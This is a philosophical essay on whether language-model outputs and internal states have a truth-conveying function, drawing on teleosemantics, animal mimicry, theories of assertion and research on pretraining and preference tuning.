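The fourth step is the doubtful one. Suppose a jeweller makes a silver pendant in the shape of an old door key. The pendant has that shape because keys of that shape opened doors. Otherwise there would have been no such keys to copy. But the pendant is not for opening doors. The jeweller liked the look of the key and would have copied it even if it had never fitted a lock. Pretraining is similar, because it would have copied the same sentences just as closely if they had all been false. On a literal reading of Millikan's third condition, the pendant may be a key that fails to open doors, just as the parrot's "good morning" seemed to be a greeting. Anyone who finds this absurd will want to require that the function play some part in the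 copying itself, not only in the history of the original.

People read a model's answer and believe it, whereas nobody tries the key-shaped pendant in a lock. Belief is the response that has kept the indicative in use. But some animals copy a signal and get the same response as the original, even though the copy doesn't share its function.

### Fireflies that copy a signal

A male firefly of the genus *Photinus* flashes, and a willing female of his species flashes back. A hungry female of another species, *Photuris versicolor*, answers the male's flash as a female of his own species would, and eats him when he arrives. *Firefly Femmes Fatales* (El-Hani, Queiroz and Stjernfelt 2009) treats this behavior, which James Lloyd investigated, as aggressive mimicry, in which a predator or parasite imitates another species to exploit it. The predator's flash has the form of the *Photinus* signal and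 gets the usual response, but its function is not to help the male find a mate.

Artiga's *Signaling without Cooperation* explains why these fireflies are a puzzle for Millikan, whose theory requires a signal's producer and consumer to have evolved to cooperate, at least partly. The predator's flashing evolved because it brought food, on occasions when there was probably no willing *Photinus* female nearby, so its function can't be to signal that there is one. Yet it is natural to explain the male's approach by saying that the flash means there is one.

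Artiga offers two solutions and does not choose between them. On the first, the predator's flash only looks like a signal. Artiga compares it to the larvae of a blister beetle, which gather into a cluster that resembles a bee. Male bees try to mate with the cluster and carry the larvae back to their colony. We can explain the male's mistake without supposing that the cluster is a bee. On the second solution, the predator's flash is a real signal because it is a copy. If *Photinus* females began to flash more brightly, the predators would probably evolve brighter flashes too. The flash then has the same meaning as the original, but is false. Stegmann, in *A Consumer-Based Teleosemantics for Animal Signals* (2009), drops the requirement of cooperation and holds that receivers alone determine what a signal means.

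If we treat a model's answer as Artiga's first solution treats the flash, it only looks like a statement. On the other views, it is a real statement that has a meaning and can be true or false. Those views fit the evidence that a model's words and sentence forms are copies. But it still doesn't follow that the answer's function is to convey a truth, because the predator's flash could have the same meaning as the original without having the function of informing the male.

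Cunha and Griesser (2021), in *Who do you trust?*, studied Siberian jays, which live in groups and call to warn of perched predators. Neighbours that intrude on a group's territory sometimes give this call when there is no predator, in order to get at the food. Such a neighbour is more like a liar than a mimic, because it uses its own species' call, which jays presumably have because true warnings have helped them. The predatory firefly's flash has no such history, since her ancestors won meals with false flashes. So a copied signal seems to keep the original's function if true instances helped its own line to persist, and to lose it if the line persisted because of false ones.

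Withrington, in *Teleosemantics and Animal Communication*, describes how the fungus *Massospora* makes infected male cicadas flick their wings as willing females do, which attracts other males and spreads the infection. Withrington thinks the fungus triggers a signalling mechanism that males already have but don't normally use. If so, the wing-flick is the cicadas' own signal, which the parasite exploits. Someone who prompts a chatbot to write fake hotel reviews exploits the indicative mood in a similar way.

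The important difference between a model's sentences and the predator's flashes is that the sentences descend from forms that true statements helped to keep in use, and pretraining does not favour false sentences as such. *Deception as Mimicry* (Artiga and Paternotte 2023) clarifies this difference by defining deceptive mimicry. A trait mimics something if its function is to cause the same representation in a receiver as the original would, by being a partial copy of it. The mimicry is deceptive if the trait's function is to cause that representation when it is false. The function of a stick insect's shape is to make a predator see a branch that isn't there. The viceroy butterfly, by contrast, looks like the monarch, and both taste unpleasant, so a predator that learns to avoid the pattern has learned something useful and both species benefit.

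Artiga and Paternotte wrote this definition for organisms, but we can extend it to programs. A base model's sentences may have no function of affecting a reader, in which case they are copies but not mimics. A chatbot trained on people's ratings may well have the function of producing the belief that a knowledgeable person's answer would produce. It would then be a mimic, but it would be deceptive only if its training had favoured false beliefs.

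### What remains of the checks on speakers

Pretraining's indifference to truth matters less if something else keeps a model's answers truthful. Among people, hearers stop believing those who mislead them, and social norms penalize lying, as Graham argues. Jays have at least the first check. When Cunha and Griesser played recorded warning calls to breeding jays in the field, the birds fled sooner and stayed away longer if the call came from a former group member than if it came from a neighbour or a stranger.

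Users of a chatbot can also withdraw their trust, but they are usually worse placed to do so, because they often ask about things they cannot easily check. A jay can ignore one neighbour and heed another, whereas the same chatbot answers questions about tax law, medicine and football, and may be reliable on only some of them. When a user gives up on a chatbot, the company bears the loss, since the model has no reputation that it wants to protect, as far as we know. On Graham's account, speakers supply truths to keep their influence over hearers, and with chatbots it is the company that has this motive.

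Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, point out that people use chatbots in many of the ways they do only because the answers are informative often enough, and that this helps to explain why chatbots continue to exist. So truth plays a part in producing the model's sentences, whereas the working of the lock played no part in producing the pendant. Developers correct a model that gives too many wrong answers, and customers leave if the developers don't. This pressure acts on whole systems rather than on individual sentences, and it is weak wherever users cannot detect an error or would rather hear something pleasant. Still, it makes the case for a truth-conveying function stronger for a chatbot's answers than for a base model's.

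The speaker who answers for what they said has no obvious replacement. If a colleague tells me the side door will be open and I find it locked, I can complain to her in particular, because she gave me her word. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* argues that the commitments people take on in speech are always directed from one speaker to another. Most philosophers who see that a chatbot leaves a gap in responsibility have tried to fill it by holding the owner responsible, but the paper disputes that this works.

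### Whether chatbots assert

Philosophers disagree about whether chatbots make assertions at all because they disagree about responsibility. Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, hold that something can make assertions only if it meets two requirements. Its outputs must have descriptive functions, meaning roughly that they are for being true or informative, and those it interacts with must be able to sanction it. They think that a model with only pretraining fails the first requirement, and that a model fine-tuned for correctness may meet the first but still fails the second.

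Williams and Bayne report that Butlin and Viebahn break the second requirement into three conditions:

1. Hearers keep track of the speaker's credibility.
2. The speaker is sensitive to the fact that they do.
3. Losing credibility is bad for the speaker.

A chatbot meets the first condition, because users can keep track of how reliable it is. It may meet the second, since human ratings shape its behaviour in training. But losing credibility is bad for something only if it has interests, and Butlin and Viebahn suggest that having interests probably requires being conscious or caring about something. They see little reason to think that current chatbots are conscious or care about anything. They give the example of a thermometer that cleans and recalibrates itself after enough presses of a button for reporting wrong readings. People keep track of its accuracy and it responds to their reports,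 but it seems absurd to say that they have sanctioned it.

The argument here depends mostly on the third condition, which is open to doubt. A dying man with no reputation to lose can still lie. Butlin and Viebahn could reply that he belongs to a practice in which people can generally be sanctioned, and that what matters is his capacity to have something at stake, which a chatbot presumably lacks.

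*The Polite Liar* (2025) takes the opposite view on whether models make assertions. If a model with no access to a calendar outputs "The meeting is at 3 PM", the paper counts this as an assertion that breaches the norms of assertion, since the model has no justification for it. Butlin and Viebahn would presumably say that the output breaches no such norms because it isn't an assertion. Cappelen and Dever, in *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), propose testing whether a machine could meet the conditions set by each competing theory of assertion, such as those that define it by its norms and those that define it as taking on a commitment.

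Williams and Bayne think that chatbots come closer to assertion than Butlin and Viebahn allow. Chatbots are informative, and they also appear to switch between kinds of speech act. They ask questions, issue warnings and tell stories, and people who complain when a chatbot makes up a fact don't complain when it makes up a character. Chatbots also defend their statements when challenged, explain their reasons and take things back, though imperfectly. Williams and Bayne consider the objections that chatbots lack understanding, beliefs and intentions, a grasp of other minds, and the right relation to the norms of assertion. They think these objections are serious, but that many of them show only that a chatbot has the relevant feature in part. People born blind, for instance, can have a partial grasp of the word "red".

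One compromise treats the chatbot as someone's proxy. Philip Nickel imagines a father who sends his eight-year-old daughter to the shop for flour, where she does the talking but the request is his. Williams and Bayne object that an ordinary chatbot conversation has no obvious counterpart to the father, because nobody at the company has decided to tell you when your local pharmacy closes. The proxy view fits better where an organization endorses the outputs in advance, as in Green and Michel's example of a police department whose AI system issues traffic fines. Even there, Butlin and Viebahn think that a proxy who only reads out a script asserts nothing, while one who is free to interpret the message makes assertions about what the person they represent believes, and so must meet the usual requirements for assertion.

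Another compromise is Fintan Mallory's view that users are playing make-believe, with the chatbot as a prop that they pretend is a speaker. Williams and Bayne reply that this puts chatbots in the same position as calculators, when chatbots seem to come closer to speaking.

Williams and Bayne propose that chatbots are "proto-asserters". If you ask a toddler what she did today and she says "zoo!", it is hard to say whether she has asserted that she went to the zoo. She may not fully grasp what the word means, and losing credibility is not bad for her in any robust sense. Williams and Bayne think she is partway to assertion, as a child who can take a few hesitant steps is partway to walking. They think chatbots are also partway there, though chatbots lack different things than she does. A thermometer doesn't qualify, because it can't defend its readings, switch to another kind of speech or understand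 anything. Green and Michel, however, think that asserting, like promising or betting, doesn't come in degrees.

The two sides agree about much of what chatbots can do and differ mainly over whether something with some features of an asserter is a partial asserter or not one at all. More important for the question about function, Butlin and Viebahn treat descriptive functions and openness to sanction as separate requirements for assertion. A sentence could have the function of conveying a truth even if nobody had asserted it, just as a thermometer's reading has the function of showing the temperature.

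### Testimony without a speaker

*Grounding Without Corrective Control* (Reynolds 2026, preprint) describes what a model does inherit from human testimony. It calls an output "answerable" to the facts to the extent that a mismatch with them can affect whether people or machines produce, accept or withdraw it. Take the sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead". If it comes from a laboratory with a calibrated instrument, a different amount of lead would have led to a different figure, and later checks can expose a mistake. If it comes from a text-only model that has produced a figure of the kind such reports usually contain, almost nothing about the sample affected the figure. The sentence means the same in both cases, and might be true in both.

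A model can be answerable to the facts in two ways. Its answerability is derivative if people corrected the training text against the facts and the effects of those corrections survive in the model's output. It is live if a new mismatch between the output and the facts can still change the output, for example through a search engine, a measuring instrument or a person who checks the answer. Training alone can supply only the derivative kind. If one city overtakes another as a country's largest after training has ended, a model that receives no new information cannot register the change. When a user points out an error, the model may correct itself for the rest of that conversation, but its weights stay the same, so it may repeat the error to the next user.

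Reynolds concludes that a model inherits artefacts of the practice of testimony but not the standing of someone who testifies. It does not take responsibility as a speaker would or trust others as a hearer would. In a comment on Grindrod's use of Millikan, Reynolds suggests that a linguistic form can keep its stabilizing function in a model even though training preserves only the effects of past coordination between speakers and hearers. Reynolds thus accepts much of the argument from copying but limits what it can show, since a form may have the function of conveying truths even if nothing now keeps it to that function.

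Training on human text does not guarantee that a model has even derivative answerability. Reynolds's example is propaganda, which can leave traces in a model as persistent as those of a scientific literature. People correct propaganda when it fails to persuade or departs from the party line, not when it is false, and a model that learns from it will inherit the results of those corrections. Ratings in post-training raise the same problem, since a model may learn accurately what raters approve of while its answers get no closer to the facts. On the matters it covers, an automatic checker, such as a program that verifies proofs, corrects answers by a standard independent of anyone's approval.

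Reynolds also predicts that training on text should preserve general patterns better than particulars such as quotations, identifiers and author lists. A model might handle a well-documented subject competently and then invent the reference that would let a reader check it. Looking up sources should especially reduce such errors. The preprint proposes experiments but does not report their results. In one, search should improve answers to medical questions that written guidelines settle, while a measuring tool should improve answers that depend on a particular patient. If search helped equally with both kinds of question, that would count against the account.

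### One sentence with four histories

Suppose a model outputs the sentence "The harvest in the northern district was the largest in ten years". The same words could have come from an encyclopaedia, a novel, a propaganda newspaper or an earlier model.

Encyclopaedias provide the simplest case. Readers keep consulting an encyclopaedia because its entries are mostly true, and editors correct those that are not. An entry reporting a good harvest would probably have been different if the harvest had been poor. A model trained on such entries can inherit both the function of conveying truths and some actual constraint by the facts. The constraint weakens if the model blends entries, for instance by attributing one district's harvest to another.

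Readers of novels kept enjoying sentences like this one whether or not any such harvest took place, so that history could pass on the function of entertaining. If a user asks for a passage from the novel and the model reproduces the sentence, nothing has gone wrong if the harvest is fictional. *Assertion and Belief* (2026) makes a similar distinction among acts of speech. Someone reading aloud has to say what is on the page, whatever they believe about it, and the paper suggests that quoting, acting and reciting are similar.

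The case is different if the user asks about the actual harvest and the model answers with the sentence from the novel. The words come from fiction, but the model learned to answer factual questions with indicatives from people who answered them to inform one another. Because this learned pattern, rather than the novel, explains why an indicative appears here, the answer has the function of informing the user, and it fails to do so.

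Propaganda passes on only one of the two things that an encyclopaedia does. A newspaper repeated the claim about the harvest because it served the party, and would have printed it even after a drought, so the claim's own history gives it the function of persuading people. The sentence also has the function of conveying a truth, as the car dealer's lie did, because its indicative form comes from the wider language, where people have mostly used it to inform each other. But that function makes the sentence no more likely to be true. If a model learned about the harvest only from such newspapers, its answer would have the function of conveying a truth on Millikan's theory, but no derivative answerability on Reynolds's.

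The fourth case is text that an earlier model produced. Someone might publish it on a website where developers collect training data for the next model. What the text passes on depends on how it was copied. If people read it, found it accurate and shared it for that reason, readers' true beliefs again help explain why copies exist. The same is true if developers keep only outputs that pass a reliable check, in which case model-written text could depend more on the facts than most human writing does. But if software publishes the text and other software collects it without anyone reading it, true beliefs play no part in that stage of the copying. On versions of the historical theory that count only recent selection, enough such stages could end the function of conveying truths, as penguins' flippers lost the function of flying.

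Unchecked model text could also affect whether readers keep trusting what they read. In the earlier example, believing every report is worthwhile only if more than two thirds of them are true. Suppose 80 per cent of the human sentences on some subject are true but only 50 per cent of the model-written ones are. If a share *m* of the sentences comes from models, the proportion of true ones is 0.8 − 0.3*m*, which falls below two thirds when *m* exceeds about 44 per cent. If the models were more accurate than the people, adding their text would make trust more worthwhile.

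Readers who can tell the sources apart can trust one and ignore the other, as the jays do. Those who can't may come to discount both. Artiga and Paternotte note that when harmless or predatory mimics become common, the original signal may work less well, and the imitated species may change its appearance. Writers who want to be believed may similarly come to rely more on things that are harder to copy, such as a familiar name or a record that readers can check.

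### When a false answer is a failure

If a user asks a chatbot for the capital of Australia and it answers "Sydney", someone who thinks that models only mimic statements will say that the answer disappoints the user's hopes but has not malfunctioned. On this view, the answer has no more of a truth-conveying function than frost that happens to form the word "open" on a shop window.

The answer has a better claim to a truth-conveying function than frost does. The model outputs an indicative sentence because people used such sentences to inform one another, and developers have kept the chatbot in service partly because its answers often do inform people. Both facts support saying that the sentence failed to do what it is for, in the broad sense in which a healthy frog fails when it snaps at a speck of dirt. The support is weaker for a base model, which has only the first of these histories.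 Whether the answer fails also depends on the request, since "Sydney" would have been a good answer if the user had asked for a common misconception.

On Butlin and Viebahn's view, "Sydney" is not an assertion, so it can't be defective by the norms of assertion. On Williams and Bayne's view, those norms apply to it only partly. Either way, people can take on the responsibility that the model lacks. Reynolds observes that generated text becomes an email or a piece of news when somebody adopts it as their own. If a reporter copies the chatbot's answer into an article, she has asserted that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and readers can ask her for a correction.

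## Whether the function reaches the model and its internal states

In *Testimonial Entitlement and the Function of Comprehension*, Graham argues that assertion can have the function of giving people true beliefs even though speakers sometimes lie. A car dealer who lies about a crash, for example, uses a sentence form with that function to give his customer a false belief. Some people take lies like this as evidence that assertion has no such function. As Graham reconstructs their argument, a function is a purpose, the purpose of an assertion is whatever the speaker wants from it, and speakers sometimes want to cause false beliefs. Graham replies that a purpose someone has on one occasion is different from a function that comes from history. A malicious surgeon could use a heart as a paperweight without changing the function of hearts. Likewise, the dealer's lie doesn't change the function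 of the indicative, provided that speakers mean to convey truths often enough to keep hearers believing.

The lie also shows that we can't infer the function of a mental state from the function of the sentence it leads to. The dealer's intention to deceive has the function of giving the customer a false belief. On Millikan's theory, his belief that the car has been in a crash has the function of matching the facts, and he relies on it being true, because otherwise he might tell the truth by accident. Neither state gets its function from the sentence. An honest dealer who hadn't heard about the crash could say the same words with a different intention and a different belief.

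A language model could therefore output sentences with a truth-conveying function while nothing inside it has a truth-directed function. The reverse is also possible, since a model trained to write plausible disinformation might need states that track the facts, as the dealer does.

### What prediction rewards

To find out what a base model's internal states are for, we can ask which states pretraining favours. The training procedure measures each error by the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. The unit is the nat. Suppose that 70 per cent of the sentences in the training text that begin "The capital of Australia is" continue with "Canberra" and 30 per cent with "Sydney", and that the model has no other clue to which will follow. If it gives "Canberra" the probability *q* and "Sydney" the rest, its average loss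 is

−0.7 ln *q* − 0.3 ln(1 − *q*).

A model that matches the shares, with *q* = 0.7, has an average loss of about 0.61 nats, the lowest possible. A model that is nearly certain of the right answer, with *q* = 0.99, averages about 1.39. It does a little better on the sentences with "Canberra", but it loses 4.6 nats on each one with "Sydney". If the proportions were reversed, the best predictor would give "Sydney" 70 per cent. Pretraining pushes the model's probabilities towards what people write, whether or not it is true.

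In practice, texts contain clues to their source. Suppose half of the sentences come from careful sources such as atlases, where 95 per cent of sentences have "Canberra", and half from careless ones, where 45 per cent do. Overall, 70 per cent still have "Canberra". A model that can distinguish the two kinds of source, and matches the shares within each, has an average loss of about 0.20 on the careful sources and 0.69 on the careless ones, or 0.44 overall instead of 0.61. So changes to the weights that make a model sensitive to the quality of a source will tend to lower its loss.

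An internal state that tracks which city is Australia's capital can help a model predict many different sentences. Careful writers agree about Canberra because they are describing the same country, so the same state could help the model predict where a newspaper will say Parliament met and where a travel guide will say the embassies are.

However, the model must also predict the careless writers, so pretraining equally favours states that track popular mistakes. It favours sensitivity to accuracy only where accuracy affects the text. An official encyclopaedia from a country with strict censorship may read just like a reliable one. If every writer on a subject shares an error, pretraining does not penalise it.

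In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein concede that pretraining puts no direct pressure on a model to represent the world or the truth. They argue that models come to represent the world anyway, and one of their main examples is Othello-GPT, a network that Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The network was given no description of the board or the rules, but it learned to output mostly legal moves. The researchers trained a separate program, called a probe, to work out from the network's internal activity whether each square was black, white or empty. The probe was wrong 1.7 per cent of the time. When they edited the activity to encode a different position, the network's predicted moves changed to match.

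Goldstein and Levinstein also describe work by Shai and colleagues, who trained the same kind of network on sequences generated by a process with hidden states. The networks' activity encoded the probability of each hidden state given the symbols so far, as well as information about possible futures beyond the next symbol. Gurnee and Tegmark found that the activity of Llama 2 models, which had learned from text alone, encoded the locations of places and the dates of events.

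Training a network to predict can therefore produce states that carry information about whatever lies behind a sequence, although the results are sometimes patchy. Vafa and colleagues found that models doing well on existing tests vary in how coherent their internal picture of a domain is. Othello also differs from human writing in an important way. A list of moves can't be wrong about the board, because the moves determine the position, so tracking what the list implies is the same as tracking the board. When a human writer makes a mistake, what the text implies differs from what is true.

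### From the sentence back to the state

Carrying information about something is not the same as having the function of doing so. Tree rings carry information about a tree's age, but trees don't have rings because the rings record it. The most direct argument that a model's states do have a truth-directed function works backwards from its sentences:

1. Some of a model's sentences have the function of giving readers true beliefs.
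2. Some of its internal states help to produce those sentences, and the model has these states because they helped.
3. If a system has a state because it helped to produce something, the state is for whatever that product is for.
4. A state can do its part in giving a reader a true belief only if it matches the facts that the sentence is about.
5. So some of the model's states have the function of matching the facts.

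We grant the first premise for the sake of argument, though it is better supported for a chatbot's answers than for a base model's. Part of the second is well supported, since editing a network's activity changes its output. Pretraining also kept the internal states because of the output they helped produce, but it did so because that output resembled human text.

This is a problem for the third premise, which reverses the direction in which functions usually pass in Millikan's theory. A product, such as a bee's dance, derives its function from its producer. A producer shares its product's function only if the product's success is part of why the producer is still there. Suppose a monk copies out fever remedies in a language he can't read. If the abbot keeps the scribes whose copies match the originals letter for letter, the function of the monk's ability to tell similar letters apart is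 to make exact copies, and the ability would serve him just as well if the remedies were useless. If the abbot kept the scribes whose remedies cured people, the ability would also have the function of curing people. Pretraining is like the abbot who checks the letters, because it compares the model's predictions with the text and never with the facts.

Someone could defend the premise by appealing to more remote effects. Perhaps the abbot checks the letters because he has noticed that exact copies cure more people. Developers likewise keep using pretraining because the resulting models are useful, and part of their usefulness is that they often give correct answers. Graham points out that one thing can have several functions, serving one by serving another. The tongue moves food around the mouth, which helps nourish the body, which helps the animal survive. A model's states could similarly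 have the immediate function of predicting text and the more remote function of informing readers.

But the longer view undermines the fourth premise. The tongue has the remote function of nourishing the body without being accurate or inaccurate about food. The monk's knack may be for curing fevers, but it doesn't represent anything about fevers. A state that makes a verb agree with its subject helps a model inform people, but it doesn't have to match any fact about Australia. To show that a state has a truth-directed function, we would have to show that it is there because it matched the facts. The function of the sentence doesn't settle this, because the answer depends on the history of the particular state.

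A state that tracks Australia's capital is a good candidate for having a truth-directed function. It would lower the loss on thousands of passages, either because it matches the facts or because it matches what careful writers say. To tell which, we have to consider cases where the two differ. If every careful writer had been wrong about the capital, matching their mistake would have lowered the loss, and matching the facts would have raised it.

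Millikan's account of consumers supports the same conclusion. On her theory, what a state represents depends on what its consumer needs it to match. The consumers of this state are the later stages of calculation, which in pretraining have the job of predicting the next token, so they need a state that matches what comes next in the text. Beavers that hear a tail slap, by contrast, need to know whether there is danger, and another beaver's opinion matters only as a sign of it. So by Millikan's test, a base model's state seems to be about what people write.

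A theory like Karen Neander's, which explains what a state is about partly by its causes, leaves more room for the state to be about the city. The careful writers agreed because Canberra is the capital. But her theory also requires that the system have the state because the state carried that information, and pretraining would have produced the same state whatever had caused the writers to agree.

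### The model as a reader

A model trains on an enormous amount of text, so it might acquire a truth-directed function the way a reader does. Graham argues that human comprehension, by which he means taking someone to have asserted something, has such a function. Comprehending an assertion normally leads straight to believing it. Assertions give people true beliefs by triggering comprehension, so the argument that assertion has the function of producing true beliefs also applies to comprehension.

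Graham makes the stronger claim that comprehension combined with filtering has the function of producing true beliefs *reliably*. Very young children believe almost everything they understand, but they soon become selective. If you call a cup a dog, a child of 16 months will pay more attention to you than to someone who names it correctly, and a child of 18 months may correct you. Three- and four-year-olds are less inclined to believe a speaker who sounds unsure and more inclined to believe one who has been right before. Later, they also check whether claims fit together. Graham argues that people filter partly because filtering screens out falsehoods.

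Pretraining can make a model sensitive to the same signs of reliability, but the model uses them to predict mistakes as well as truths. When a training text calls a cup a dog, nothing screens the mistake out, and a model that can recognize a careless writer will predict that writer's mistakes better. Children who trust the wrong person may end up without a biscuit, but a model's loss includes no extra penalty for predicting a false statement that appears in the training text.

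A model does something closer to comprehension when it uses the beginning of a text to predict the rest. If a ship's log records a storm, the next entry may well mention a torn sail, so a state that registers the storm will lower the loss. The same is true if the storm is in a novel. Pretraining therefore favours states that match what the text describes, whether or not the description is true. People also need this ability to follow a story. But someone reading the log also comes to believe that there was a storm, and pretraining doesn't favour models that take this further step.

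A base model could still be accurate without having accuracy as a function. Graham considers a person who acquires a reliable way of forming beliefs by accident, such as through a mutation. The beliefs are mostly true, but the process has no function, because its earlier successes don't explain why it exists. A base model's accuracy is not accidental, since it comes from the accuracy of its sources. But if the model's states persisted only because they matched the text, then their matching the facts, like the sound of a heartbeat, is a side effect.

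Later training could give a model something much more like Graham's function. Developers might ask a chatbot questions whose answers they know, let it read web pages of mixed quality, and reward it for correct answers. Changes to the weights that make it discount unreliable pages would then persist because they lead to correct answers. This would closely resemble the child's filtering, whether or not we call the result a belief.

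In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue that a model's relation to human writing resembles ours, and they describe a language model as a further link in the chain of testimony. Most people know of enriched uranium only from others, but their thoughts are still about uranium. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a model's states can be connected to it in the same indirect way. They don't claim that this gives the states a function, which they consider much harder to show.

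### Training for accuracy

On their view, a state inside a system is about something in the world if it carries information about that thing and a history of selection has given it the function of doing so. For language models, they distinguish the proximate function of predicting the next token from ultimate functions, the broader goals that a model serves by predicting. An ultimate function, such as describing things accurately, can concern the world.

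Coelho Mollo and Millière's main argument is about post-training. Suppose people compare pairs of answers from a model and pick the one with more truths and fewer falsehoods. Developers then adjust the weights to make the preferred answers more probable and the rejected ones less so, a method called direct preference optimization. They argue that this selects internal states for carrying the information about the world that makes an answer accurate, which gives those states the function of tracking the relevant facts. If those states also influence the model's output, the output is about the world too, however readers interpret it.

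They are more tentative about pretraining. In a Brains Blog post about the finished paper, they say that predicting text may sometimes be enough, most plausibly in formally constrained domains such as board games, where tracking the position helps predict the next move. The published version, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), argues that language models can meet both conditions without images or a body.

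The paired-answers example assumes that the judges prefer the truer answer. Real judges make mistakes, and this is the basis for a rival view. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, applies the same kind of theory and argues that current models have trouble meeting the selection condition. It concludes that a pretrained model's internal states represent statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning then redirects those states towards human beliefs, as people express them in text and ratings.

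Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, makes a related objection, that a model's history of selection is connected to the world through human raters. Cojocariu argues that historical theories of content became credible by explaining creatures without language, which evolution selected for feeding and fleeing, and that the theories lose their explanatory power when training selects for linguistic adequacy. An eagle will catch a careless monkey whatever the other monkeys think about eagles, but in training a false answer that every judge believes does as well as a true one.

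However, a learner's states can be about the facts even when its rewards depend on a judge's view of those facts. For example, a trainer might reward a guide dog for stopping at kerbs. The reward depends on whether the trainer thinks there is a kerb, but the state that makes the dog stop is presumably about kerbs. If the trainer habitually tensed the lead at each kerb, the dog might have learned to respond to the lead instead. So we need to know what the learner could detect, and which of those things earned it the rewards.

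A language model can often learn both the facts and the judges' opinions, since human writing contains evidence of each. Training favours one or the other depending on the kind of mistakes the judges make. If their mistakes are random, no state can predict them, and a state that tracks the facts will do as well as any. If their mistakes are systematic, as when most of the judges believe that Sydney is Australia's capital, a state that tracks the shared mistake will do better. The ICML paper's conclusion therefore seems right for subjects on which judges make the same mistakes, and Coelho Mollo and Millière's conclusion seems right for subjects on which judges look things up and rarely err.

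Automatic checks don't rely on human judges. When developers reward a model for computer code that passes a test, training reinforces a state that helps the model anticipate how the code will behave because the state is right about that. The outcome therefore depends on the world, much as it does for the monkey. But people still chose the test and may have chosen it badly, as a trainer may teach a dog to stop in the wrong places. Many of the questions people ask chatbots also have no such test.

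Grindrod thinks that neither stage of training gives a model's states the right kind of function. For pretraining, Grindrod imagines a sophisticated artificial language whose expressions have no connection to anything in the world. A model trained on text in this language would plausibly become very good at predicting it and could produce more of it. Success at prediction therefore doesn't require states whose function is to track the world. But this doesn't show that our models learned to predict without tracking anything outside the text. Our texts come from people describing things, so a state that tracks those things might lower the loss on our texts, even though no such state could help with Grindrod's language. The stronger reason for doubt is that a state that tracked only what people say would have lowered the loss just as much.

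Grindrod says it would be odd if fine-tuning, a relatively marginal procedure, determined whether a model has states that are about the world. People began asking whether models have such states because the models were impressive, and most of what made them impressive came from pretraining. For instance, OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, beat earlier fine-tuned models on a range of language tasks without any fine-tuning of its own.

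The amount of training a system has had is a poor guide to its functions, though. Breeders shaped a guide dog's ancestors over many generations, and the dog spends only months with its trainer, but it stops at kerbs because the trainer taught it to. Fine-tuning has also become less marginal since Grindrod wrote, and Coelho Mollo and Millière say in their post that it is increasingly central to what models can do.

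Grindrod's argument is more persuasive as a point about explanation. If a model can write fluently without any state that has the function of tracking the world, its fluency is not evidence that it has such states. Grindrod accepts this and still holds that the model's sentences are meaningful, since their meaning comes from a language that people already share. The two claims are compatible because a sentence and the state that produced it can have different histories, as in the example of the dealer's lie.

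*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* asks whether a pattern of relations inside a model could represent something by sharing its structure, as a map does. It answers that the correspondence alone isn't enough, but that models may represent things in the world if it plays the right role. It treats models' restriction to text as the main obstacle. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue against relying on structure alone because some matching structure is trivially easy to find. A map of Canberra's streets might happen to match the wiring of a radio without being a map of the radio.

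Graham mentions that Alvin Plantinga and Ernest Sosa defend accounts of well-formed belief much like his but reject his reliance on historical functions. Coelho Mollo and Millière do rely on history, but they allow that the best theory of content for neural networks may be quite different from the one for animals. They also suggest that a model's states might track features of the world that don't match human concepts. A state could then have a truth-directed function even if no English sentence expressed exactly what it was tracking.

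The ICML paper argues that, at least in the case of understanding, a system can have competence relevant to the world without its states being directed at the world. Whether the function reaches the model and its internal states therefore matters less for the paper than one might expect. But the question of function remains, because whether something understands Australian geography is a separate question from whether any of its states is supposed to be correct.

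### What the designers wanted

Designers' intentions are another possible source of a truth-directed function. A thermostat has such a function because its makers built it to show the room's actual temperature. If it shows 19 degrees when the room is at 23, it has failed, even if it is the first of its kind. But not every function that comes from design is truth-directed. A printer's makers built it to reproduce a file on the page, so a printer that accurately prints a false sentence has done its job.

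Wheeler traces the connection between a model's output and meaning to its designers' purposes, so those purposes matter to the question of truth. A base model that a company supplies for continuing any text is closer to the printer. A chatbot that the company offers to answer questions is closer to the thermostat, at least when someone asks it a factual question. When the same chatbot is writing a short story, it is more like the printer.

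According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, preference tuning aims at criteria such as helpfulness, harmlessness, and honesty or factual accuracy. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models both make honesty towards users a central requirement. Honesty differs from accuracy, because someone who mistakenly believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia is being honest when they say so. An accurate model's sentences match the world, but an honest model's sentences match whatever plays the part of belief in the model. A developer who asks for honesty therefore assumes that something in the model plays that part.

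A written purpose is also weak evidence about what a model will do. Graham distinguishes functions that come from design from functions that come from history. An inventor can design a device to do something it never manages to do. But a thing has a historical function only if earlier things of its kind performed that function often enough to explain why later ones exist. A developer who announces that a new chatbot is for giving accurate answers may immediately give it that function without making its answers any more accurate. If the chatbot instead had the function because accurate answers kept it and its predecessors in use, many of their answers must have been accurate.

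Ruyant's *What do Large Language Models Represent?* takes a different view of what the makers contribute. It argues that language models represent a class of appropriate text, which their makers construct, rather than directly representing the world. People mostly use the models to generate fictitious instances of that class. On this account, truth could still matter to a model's output. If the makers count only accurate answers as appropriate replies to factual questions, an answer that names Sydney as Australia's capital is a bad example of what the model is meant to produce. But the standard would apply to the text, and no state inside the model would have to be about Australia.

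Designers' intentions can give a function to a whole system more easily than to its internal states. Unlike a watchmaker, who chooses every wheel and knows what each is for, developers set up a training procedure and usually don't know which states it will produce, so they can't have intended any particular state to track Australia's capital. But a fruit grower who breeds for sweetness favours an enzyme that makes apples sweeter by keeping the sweeter trees, even without having heard of the enzyme. In the same way, developers' intentions can give a state a function by determining which changes training keeps. Whether that function is truth-directed depends on whether the changes were kept because they made answers true or because they made them acceptable to a judge.

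This could change if developers learn more about their models' internal states. If they identified a state that tracks whether a statement is true, and strengthened it for that reason, they would give it a truth-directed function by design, as a watchmaker gives functions to the parts of a watch. This would hold even if pretraining had produced the state only because it helped to predict text.

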